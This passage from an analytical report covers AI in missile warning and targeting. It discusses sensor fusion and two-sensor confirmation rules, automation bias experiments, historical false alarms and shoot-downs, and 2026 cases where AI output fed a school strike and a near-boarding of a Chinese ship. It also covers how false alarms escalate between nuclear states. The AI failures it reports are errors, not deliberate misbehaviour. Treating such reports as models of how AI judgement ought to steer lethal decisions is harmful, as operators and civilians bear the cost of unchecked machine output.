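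If the model's likelihood ratio is wrong, it can report a probable attack when only one sensor has raised an alarm. In the invented example, suppose the satellite detects an unfamiliar pattern of light, which the model wrongly treats as a billion times more likely in an attack than on a quiet day. The radar raises no alarm, which is about 100 times less likely in an attack, so the combined ratio is ten million. With a base rate of one in a million, the odds are ten to one in favour of an attack, and the screen shows a probability of 91 per cent. A rule requiring two separate alarms would not confirm the attack, because the radar raised none.

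The fused verdict would be correct if the factor of a billion were, but no realistic set of examples is large enough to check that factor, and learned detectors can give their highest scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Requiring two alarms limits how much one sensor can contribute, whatever its score. However, it also means that the defenders sometimes discard good evidence and always have to wait for the second sensor. Marsh estimates that radar confirmation arrives between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. For a missile from a nearby submarine, confirmation at 9.5 minutes would leave a president no time to decide before the last moment for a counterstrike.

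Fusion can also hide the origin of an alarm. In the June 1980 incident with the faulty chip, the command posts had direct data from some of the sensors as well as a processed display from NORAD. The display showed missiles but the sensors did not, which was one reason officers concluded that the warning was false. Until then, a duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, had instructions to alert their crews at any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that afterwards, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data first.

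The research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) finds the same incident less comforting, because the officers gave the display a lot of weight even though they could see that the sensors had detected nothing. If a sophisticated AI had generated the display, calling NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the AI arrived at it.

Richter and Tom apply this concern to China. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles, so it can strike back before the missiles explode. China therefore has the two kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology requires. Richter and Tom nevertheless conclude, mostly from two kinds of evidence, that it probably lacks the safeguard.

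China's 2020 textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* stresses rapid response and says very little about false alarms. The director of a Rocket Force research office was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Researchers associated with China's Korla missile test complex proposed fusing data from many sensors to make missile detection faster and more automatic, and two other studies with military authors used AI-assisted models to produce a fused result. Several Chinese analysts also expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones, which would reduce the risk of acting on a false alarm without slowing the response.

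Richter and Tom also report contrary evidence. Chinese military researchers have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them, and a writer in the armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. They also concede that fusion does not prove that China has no two-sensor rule, and that secrecy makes it hard to conclude anything with high confidence.

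Their evidence shows what Chinese researchers like to work on and publish, which supports a narrower claim than "probably lacks". A rule about when officers may report an attack to the leadership would be secret in any country, so its absence from journals is weak evidence that it does not exist. American forces also want to combine satellite and radar data, and FORGE is meant to help them do it. Whether fusion undermines confirmation depends on what operators see and what the rules require of them, and technical papers about recognition methods seldom cover either.

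The most useful part of the study is its list of signs that would point to a safeguard. One is that officers use the fused results only as advice, not as the basis for using nuclear weapons. Another is more discussion of false alarms among China's leaders. The most concrete sign is a separate assessment for each type of sensor, which Richter and Tom call "dual algorithms". One program assesses the infrared data, another assesses the radar data, and the officers see both results. Richter and Tom find few of these signs in Chinese publications so far.

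A military can use fusion and still keep separate assessments. Officers could use a fused track to find a missile early and follow it, but require two separate verdicts before they report an attack. The verdicts would have to come from programs that share as little as possible. If a single network reads all the data and gives separate scores for the satellite and the radar, both scores can contain the same mistake.

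## What operators do with an AI alarm

An operator who receives an alarm can check it, accept it unchecked or ignore it. The choice depends on what the screen shows, what the operator can check by other means, how much time is left and how serious it would be to overrule the machine wrongly.

### What the operator can see and check

| Operator | What the screen shows | Independent check | Time | If the operator wrongly overrules the machine |
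|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage officer | An X-ray image with a marked shape | Open the bag | Minutes | A weapon gets through |
| Mobile gun crew | A drone's track on a tablet | Look, listen or use a thermal sight | A few minutes | The drone reaches its target |
| Missile-warning operator | A warning, perhaps without the sensor data | Ask about another kind of sensor | Under two minutes | The president loses time to respond |

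The last row comes from a fictional scene in *Prove It Before You Use It*, a 2023 essay by Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues. In 2028, a technical sergeant at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado watches for missile attacks. The sergeant used to check each warning against the sensor's settings and raw data, but new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible. When the screen shows an incoming missile, the sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate and report it, but has no way to check whether the warning is correct.

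The scene is fiction, and the Space Force may well keep the raw data available. But the scene shows that a human check is worthless when the operator sees only the algorithm's verdict, because even a careful, well-trained operator then has no grounds for disagreeing with it.

The consequences of disagreeing with an AI alarm can make operators more or less likely to do so. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that psychologists have repeatedly found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This gives operators an incentive not to act on an alarm. An air-defence crew under attack has the opposite incentive, because they may die if they hold fire and the alarm is real.

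### Automation bias and alarm neglect

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, the operator acts on a wrong output. In an *error of omission*, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alarm. *Alarm neglect* is the opposite tendency, in which operators stop responding to alarms because most of them have been false.

Suppose a system sends an operator 500 alarms a month, of which five are real. An operator who checks an alarm properly has a 5 per cent chance of accepting it if it is false and a 90 per cent chance if it is real. The table shows the average monthly result for three ways of working.

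| What the operator does | False alarms acted on | Real threats acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every alarm | 25 | 4.5 |
| Accepts half unchecked and checks the rest | 260 | 4.75 |
| Dismisses half unchecked and checks the rest | 12 | 2.25 |

Automation bias multiplies the actions on false alarms by ten and catches hardly any more threats. Neglect halves the number of threats caught.

Automation bias is more likely when the machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making a detector more accurate can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Falcone and colleagues add that a missile-warning system is correct almost every day because nobody attacks. Operators may take years without a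 false alarm as proof that the system can recognise an attack, though those years hardly test that ability.

Operators are more likely to neglect alarms when false alarms are frequent and they have other work to do. In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave students alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. Most students responded to about the same percentage of alarms as were true. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 75 per cent of them is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a person who responds to every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time.

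People also miss rare threats when they check. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30 per cent when 1 in 100 did. The 90 per cent in the example above may therefore be too high for an operator who sees one real threat among 100 alarms.

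### Experiments with the public and with cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on AI advice in a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some of these features partly or wholly hidden.

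In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the source as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. But these figures count every change of answer, including corrections, so they measure willingness to take advice rather than automation bias.

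In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and the public group did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds with correct advice, in which this mistake was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, the statistical model's estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public group, which are better measures of how often bad advice misleads people.

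Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that distrust was far more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four ninths of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 524 decisions. The study analysed 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to have included rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected the AI.

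The comparison between cadets and the public also has problems. During practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing does no worse by following advice, even if it is wrong half the time. The cadets also all attended one American academy and took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. The difference persisted when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but they acknowledge they cannot prove military training caused it.

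A twelve-minute survey can show whether a label such as "extensively tested" affects people's choices. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had that label, while young members of the public responded almost the same way with or without it. But the task leaves out most of what makes an operator's job difficult, such as fatigue, radio traffic, a superior who wants an answer and weeks without a real threat. It also cannot measure errors of omission. Above all, participants had to give an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a real alarm usually comes before the operator has made a judgment.

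A study of radiologists suggests that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82 per cent of images when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Radiologists do not work under fire, but their task is similar to that of an analyst checking labels on satellite images.

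### The Vincennes and Patriot shoot-downs

Two well-documented disasters involved automation that did not use machine learning. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and read the identification codes they transmitted.

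The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's data tapes showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. Crew members had reported a descending aircraft and called it an F-14 fighter. One operator had seen a military code, which may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a smaller display and pass it on by voice. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

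Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of data had probably played a major part. Once the crew expected an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit that expectation. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output, and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner. The investigation supports the narrower claim that Aegis had the correct altitude and code, but that people had to identify the aircraft from these, and the display made that harder.

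On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, the operators of an American Patriot battery believed a false alarm and shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system's rules had classified the Tornado, from the way it was flying, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado also did not answer the battery's electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, probably because its equipment had failed.

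Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad for the weapons Iraq had. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The crews had learned to respond quickly to a heavy missile attack, but the panel counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks, so nearly everything that flew past them was friendly.

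Horowitz and Kahn note that the established practice was to use the automated settings by default. An operator who follows such a practice may show no personal bias. Warning operators to stay alert will not correct a bias that is built into the procedure.

Air-defence crews still make such mistakes without machine learning. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier over the Red Sea, after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, faulted the captain's decision, the crew's training and coordination, and problems with identification equipment. It did not attribute the error to a learned detector. A fair assessment of AI should compare it with the actual record of human crews, including errors like this one.

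### Minab and the limits of human approval

AI's role in the American strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war remains unclear. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people working from outdated information. The Pentagon had not formally released its findings more than 120 days after the strike, according to the Associated Press (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that they were still unpublished on 23 October.

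*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises American reports from September on leaks from the investigation into the strike on an Iranian primary school. The school's site was once a military facility, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence.

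If this account is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as reassurance, although giving warnings may never have been the software's task. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that investigators also blamed staffing cuts. The headline overstates the finding, because the article lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. That does not establish that a detector misread an image, since a program could also recommend a site because an old database entry listed it as military.

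Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software could now do the checking that some staff wrongly assumed it was already doing. This will help only if the software can read notes like the one from 2019 and staff know how often it misses an inconsistency.

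Witnesses at a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, heard five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Before the hearing, Human Rights Watch had asked states in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) to keep the speed and scale of military AI systems within their users' cognitive capacities.

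The argument holds if approvers lack the time, the information or the authority to refuse. American forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If 20 teams had divided the targets and reviewed them around the clock that day, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target. A single team would have had less than a minute and a half. Staff probably prepared many of the targets earlier, so the actual review time per target could be much longer. The military has published neither the review times nor the number of targets that reviewers rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether approval was a real check.

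In July 2026 three members of the House introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In UN talks in March, the US delegation had rejected the term "human control", as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports. The bill addresses automation bias directly, but the Minab target could have passed this check, because the outdated database entry was a non-AI source and would have confirmed it. A useful rule would also require the source to be recent and independent of the information the AI used.

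### Which remedies work

Operators need the raw data to check an alarm independently, and the *Vincennes* investigation recommended showing altitude on the large screens. The Chinese ship episode of 2026 ended safely because officials went back to the underlying intelligence. But raw data help only people who can interpret them in the time available. A gun crew can check an alarm by listening to a recording of the engine. Few people could check a network's classification of a tiny infrared smudge in two minutes, so missile-warning operators would benefit more from a separate result for each sensor.

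The evidence that explanations help users judge an AI's output is weaker than their popularity suggests. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, concludes that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. It found that designs worked best when they made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. One such design asks operators for their own judgement before showing them the AI's, as the aircraft experiments did. This is practical for an analyst with a queue of images, but not for a crew that only looks for a threat once the alarm sounds.

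Calibrated confidence scores help people decide when to trust a machine, but may not improve their decisions. In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), people who saw the scores relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right. The decisions they made with the AI were still no more accurate, partly because they knew little that the AI did not. For rare threats, a calibrated score may be so low that operators start to ignore every alarm.

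A second reviewer, like a second sensor, adds much less if they make the same errors as the first. If each reviewer lets through 5 per cent of false alarms, both let through 0.25 per cent when they judge independently, but 2.6 per cent when the second copies the first one's verdict half the time. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2001) found that automation bias persisted among professional pilots working in two-person crews. A second reviewer should therefore judge the evidence before seeing the first verdict, and ideally have different evidence.

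The same experiment found no benefit from teaching pilots about automation bias or from displaying prompts to verify the automation. Letting people experience failures has worked better. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The sample was small, and the study does not show how long the effect would last in a crew that went months without seeing a failure.

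Airport scanners can help officers stay practised at spotting rare threats by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags and telling the officers afterwards whether they caught them. Officers see threats more often this way, and the airport can measure how many each officer misses. An air-defence unit could do something similar in exercises by planting both false alarms and missed threats and recording how often the crew corrects the machine. It would need to keep the planted data strictly separate from live warnings, because simulated data once caused a false alarm at NORAD.

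## How a false alarm can lead to escalation

Most false alarms lead only to an unnecessary bag search or a wasted trip to a suspected firing point. Between armed states, a false alarm is dangerous because one side may act on it and the other may notice that action.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Escalation is *deliberate* if a state intends it. It is *inadvertent* if a state does not expect its action to escalate the conflict, usually because it does not realise that the action crosses a line that matters to its rival. It is *accidental* if it results from a mistaken or unauthorised action.

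A false alarm can cause accidental, inadvertent or deliberate escalation. An air-defence crew that mistakes an airliner for a bomber and shoots it down escalates accidentally. A government that responds to an alarm by sending bomber crews to their aircraft may escalate inadvertently, if its rival mistakes the precaution for preparation to attack. A leader who orders a counterstrike in the mistaken belief that missiles are on their way escalates deliberately. Stricter rules for opening fire could prevent the shoot-down, but they would not prevent the counterstrike, because the leader may follow every rule and still act on a false belief.

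### From detection to response

The table follows a false alarm during a crisis between two nuclear-armed states.

| Step | What can stop the process | What removes that check |
|---|---|---|
| A detector reports a threat that is not there | An independent sensor shows nothing | Shared software, or too little time to wait for the other sensor |
| An officer reports it upward | Someone looks at the underlying data | A report that hides where its claims came from |
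| Commanders raise the alert or use force | They wait, or choose a step they can reverse | Launch on warning, or weapons that fire automatically |
| The other side detects the change | A call explains it | Nuclear and conventional forces that share equipment |
| The other side responds | It waits, or takes a smaller step | Fear of losing its own forces if it waits |

Short warning time weakens all of these checks. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their missiles would reach each other much sooner. SIPRI notes that this increases the pressure to retaliate against a perceived attack. Their proximity also gives both countries a reason for restraint, since radioactive fallout could drift back over the state that fired.

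Waiting for impact is the most reliable check, because a false alarm produces no explosions. A state gives up this check if it plans to launch its own missiles before the incoming ones land. Marsh used the term *launch on warning* only for acting on one kind of sensor, but SIPRI uses it for any force ready to launch within minutes, as Russia's and America's are. France has no launch-on-warning policy. China and India typically store warheads away from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any launch. This may be changing in China, which the Pentagon assessed in 2025 can detect incoming missiles and strike back before they explode.

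Whether a false alarm leads to escalation also depends on how many people must agree to a strike. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. Giving a second person the authority to refuse adds a check but makes the decision take minutes longer.

Some weapons can fire without a commander's decision. Warships, for example, carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because the crew would have only seconds to react. If guns over a crowded border worked the same way, a false alarm would cause them to fire before anyone could intervene.

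A rival may also be unable to tell a conventional precaution from a nuclear one. Specialists use the word *entanglement* for nuclear and conventional forces that share equipment. SIPRI's examples include American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and conventional attacks; American stealth bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons but can also attack ships; and Russia's Iskander launchers, which fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If the United States received a false warning of a conventional attack on an air base and flew its stealth bombers elsewhere to protect them, Russia would see nuclear-capable bombers taking off without knowing why.

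A false alarm is more likely to lead to escalation in a crisis, when people have less time to check it. Suppose a false alarm has to get past four independent checks, each of which stops 90 per cent of the false alarms that reach it. One false alarm in 10,000 gets past all four. If people in a crisis have so little time that each check stops only half, one in 16 gets through, which is 625 times as many. The percentages are invented, but a shortage of time does weaken all the checks at once, so a good safety record in calm years is weak evidence of safety in a crisis.

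### When each side's precaution alarms the other

Suppose states A and B are in a severe crisis, and the chance that B attacks on a given day is one in 1,000. A has the missile-warning sensor from the earlier example, and it raises a false alarm. At this base rate, about half of the sensor's alarms are real, so A's officials put the probability of an attack at 50 per cent and send their bomber crews to the aircraft.

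B's satellites photograph the crews. B's analysts believe that A is 50 times as likely to do this before an attack as on an ordinary day of the crisis, so they raise their estimate of an attack by A from one in 1,000 to about one in 20. That is enough to justify a precaution, so B moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons.

A sees the missiles leave. Its analysts know that B would certainly move them before an attack, but would do so on only 5 per cent of ordinary crisis days. They therefore multiply the odds of an attack by 1/0.05, or 20. This raises the odds from about 1:1 to 20:1, and A's estimate of the probability of an attack from about 50 to 95 per cent.

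A's analysts have made a mistake, because this was not an ordinary crisis day. A's own bomber crews were already on board. The correct likelihood ratio is

P(missiles move | B is attacking, A is on alert) / P(missiles move | B is not attacking, A is on alert)

If B would move its missiles in response to 80 per cent of such alerts, the ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25, and A's estimate should rise only from 50 to 55 per cent.

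A takes the movement of B's missiles as confirmation of the original alarm, but that false alarm led to the movement, so the two are not independent evidence of a threat. Independent sensors cannot prevent this mistake, because it does not require a second sensor to fail. B's missiles did move, and A's satellites photographed them correctly.

A model trained to detect signs of attack could easily make the same mistake. Its training data would contain many ordinary days but very few on which a rival reacted to a full alert, so it would learn the 5 per cent figure and not the 80 per cent one. Designers could add A's own alert level as an input, but the model would still have few examples to learn its effect from. If both sides also automated their precautions, each could react to the other several times before anyone called the other side.

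In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed how, out of fear, each side may strike first because it expects the other to do so for the same reason. Paul Bracken made a similar argument about warning systems in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). He argued that American and Soviet forces had become so closely linked that an alert on one side could raise the other's alert level.

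NATO's exercise Able Archer in November 1983 is a partial historical example. The alliance rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert. A presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack, but the episode supports Bracken's claim that one side's activity can change the other's alert level. The escalation stopped there because Perroots chose not to respond, which would have been the wrong choice if the Soviet Union had been preparing to attack.

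### The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Military warning systems raised false alarms of nuclear attack long before they could have used machine learning. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, wrote in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning system by mistake. Accounts differ on how this happened. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, blames a technician who loaded a training tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the National Security Archive's introduction to declassified documents, says the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer system.

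American missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes the satellites had not confirmed any missiles, and officials decided against retaliation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, radar sites also reported no attack, and relations with Moscow were calm enough that officials doubted the warning from the start.

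Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter about the "tremendous danger" of the false alarm, according to UPI (2019). If Soviet forces had detected the American preparations at a tenser time, Brezhnev might have ordered a military response.

Test data caused another, much smaller incident on 5 March 1980. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), staff were running simulations at a new radar site, not yet operational, when the system mistook a simulated target for a real one. A minute later NORAD called a missile display conference, the lowest level of its telephone consultations. The officers had followed their procedures exactly, and the process stopped there.

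Three more false warnings came within two weeks. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the US defense secretary to President Carter, attributes all three to one multiplexer, a device that combines streams of data, in NORAD's computer system. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and officers immediately recognised it as an error. The second, on 3 June, lasted about 30 minutes, roughly as long as a Soviet missile would have taken to arrive. The direct sensor data showed no missiles. Officers also had reason to doubt the display because the number of missiles on it jumped from two to zero and then to 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

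Engineers then changed the software to recognise a repeat of the error. Even though the software was conventional, it did not immediately identify a similar fault on 6 June, three days after the first. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers kept the response below the level of a threat assessment conference, but some bomber crews still started their engines.

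The false alarm of 26 September 1983 was more dangerous because it came at a tense time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles, and the duty officer near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his commanders. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rockets.

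Ground radars could not have seen the supposed missiles yet, so Petrov had no second sensor to check. He said the decision took about five minutes. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, distrusted the new satellite system, and reported a false alarm. Evidence about the incident comes mostly from the recollections of former officers, whereas the American cases are documented in memos written within days of the events.

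Petrov was probably not the only safeguard against a Soviet launch. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that retaliation would have required confirmation from several sources. This is plausible, and it means later officers could have stopped the process. But they would have had less time than Petrov, and if he had reported a real attack, they would have been more likely to believe further signs of one.

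### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

In the closest documented case involving AI, a chatbot mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for parts of a nuclear weapons programme. The resulting intelligence report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

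The intelligence on the ship's manifest came from US Special Operations Command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). The analyst who gave it to the chatbot did not notice the error and sent the report up the chain of command. AI also put the report in a standard format, which Schuler suggests made the flawed analysis look like a normal intelligence product.

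Commanders accepted the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that a chatbot had produced the conclusion, and they called off the boarding. The ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The false alarm got past the analyst and the first commanders, and was caught when someone looked at the underlying data. We cannot tell whether this was luck or the normal result of checking without knowing what prompted the closer look. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for catching them. If they are right, there are other cases that nobody has published.

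CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, noted that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Without the model's name, outsiders cannot judge whether a newer one would have made the same mistake.

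An unnamed US defence official told Europa Press that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and remains committed to the "rigorous verification" of intelligence, but declined to discuss the case. The Chinese government had not commented by then, and neither government appears to have given an account since. US officials were more open about the false alarms of 1980. Hart and Goldwater gave the Senate Armed Services Committee (1980) their findings four months after the June alarms, with an unclassified version for the public.

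One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is a personal judgement, and an earlier case gives reason for some caution about it. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly reported that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, with China's consent, and found none. China demanded an apology, but the dispute remained diplomatic. An armed boarding without consent, in the middle of a war, would have been more dangerous, especially if anyone had opened fire, but it would still have taken several more decisions to start another war.

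The 1993 case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. The chatbot let one analyst quickly turn fragments of information into a finished report, apparently without a colleague who would have asked for the evidence.

The error was in the intelligence analysis. No radar or camera misread the ship, and the intercepted signals may have been accurate, so the episode provides no evidence about how often learned detectors misclassify radar returns or infrared images. It does show that a false conclusion from AI can go uncorrected until aircraft are in the air. It also supports the advice of Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that analysts must keep checking information against several sources.

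### How AI outside the nuclear forces could raise nuclear risk

Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI argues that these promises are not enough, because AI in conventional forces can affect what leaders believe before they make such a decision.

The first is *decision support*, software that helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. It can describe where a rival's missile launchers are, predict that they will soon fire, or recommend striking them. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that even a description can push people towards escalation through its wording and layout. They expect software to predict physical events, such as where a missile will land, much better than intentions, such as whether a government means to use that missile. A person may still make the final decision, but would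 base it on information about the rival that comes largely from software.

Their further claim that AI cannot, at least for now, exercise doubt as Petrov did is too strong, because a detector can give a low confidence score and a language model can list reasons why an alarm may be false. But a sensor's classifier could not have used Petrov's best argument, which came from an understanding of nuclear strategy, not from the satellite data. A system that includes such arguments would need a reliable way to weigh them against the sensor data, and there are no real nuclear attacks to test it on.

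The other use is in *counterforce*, attacks on a rival's military forces, including the nuclear weapons it would need for retaliation. Learned detectors can help find mobile launchers in satellite images, and autonomous weapons can help reach them. A state that fears losing its launchers may disperse them early, give more officers the authority to fire, or use them before they are destroyed. This danger does not require a false alarm, because a state would have more to fear from a detector that correctly found every launcher than from one that made mistakes.

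SIPRI thinks large arsenals will probably remain hard to destroy in the near future, because an attacker would have to find submarines and destroy hardened silos or many air bases at once. The smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. Concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

Russia's war in Ukraine has brought conventional drones into nuclear policy. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against bases for Russia's strategic bombers and against an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drone attacks among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. An attack on a warning radar is a particular problem because it may remove the second sensor that would have exposed a later false alarm.

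Chernavskikh and Palayer support their argument with examples and reasoning, but do not estimate how much AI changes the probability of nuclear war. They call their work a first step and leave open whether AI creates new risks or mainly worsens old ones. Most of their cases seem to involve old risks, since entanglement, short warning times and misplaced trust in computers all existed in 1980. Automatic searches for mobile launchers are more plausibly a new risk, because people could never have examined enough images to do the same work.

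### What wargames have tested

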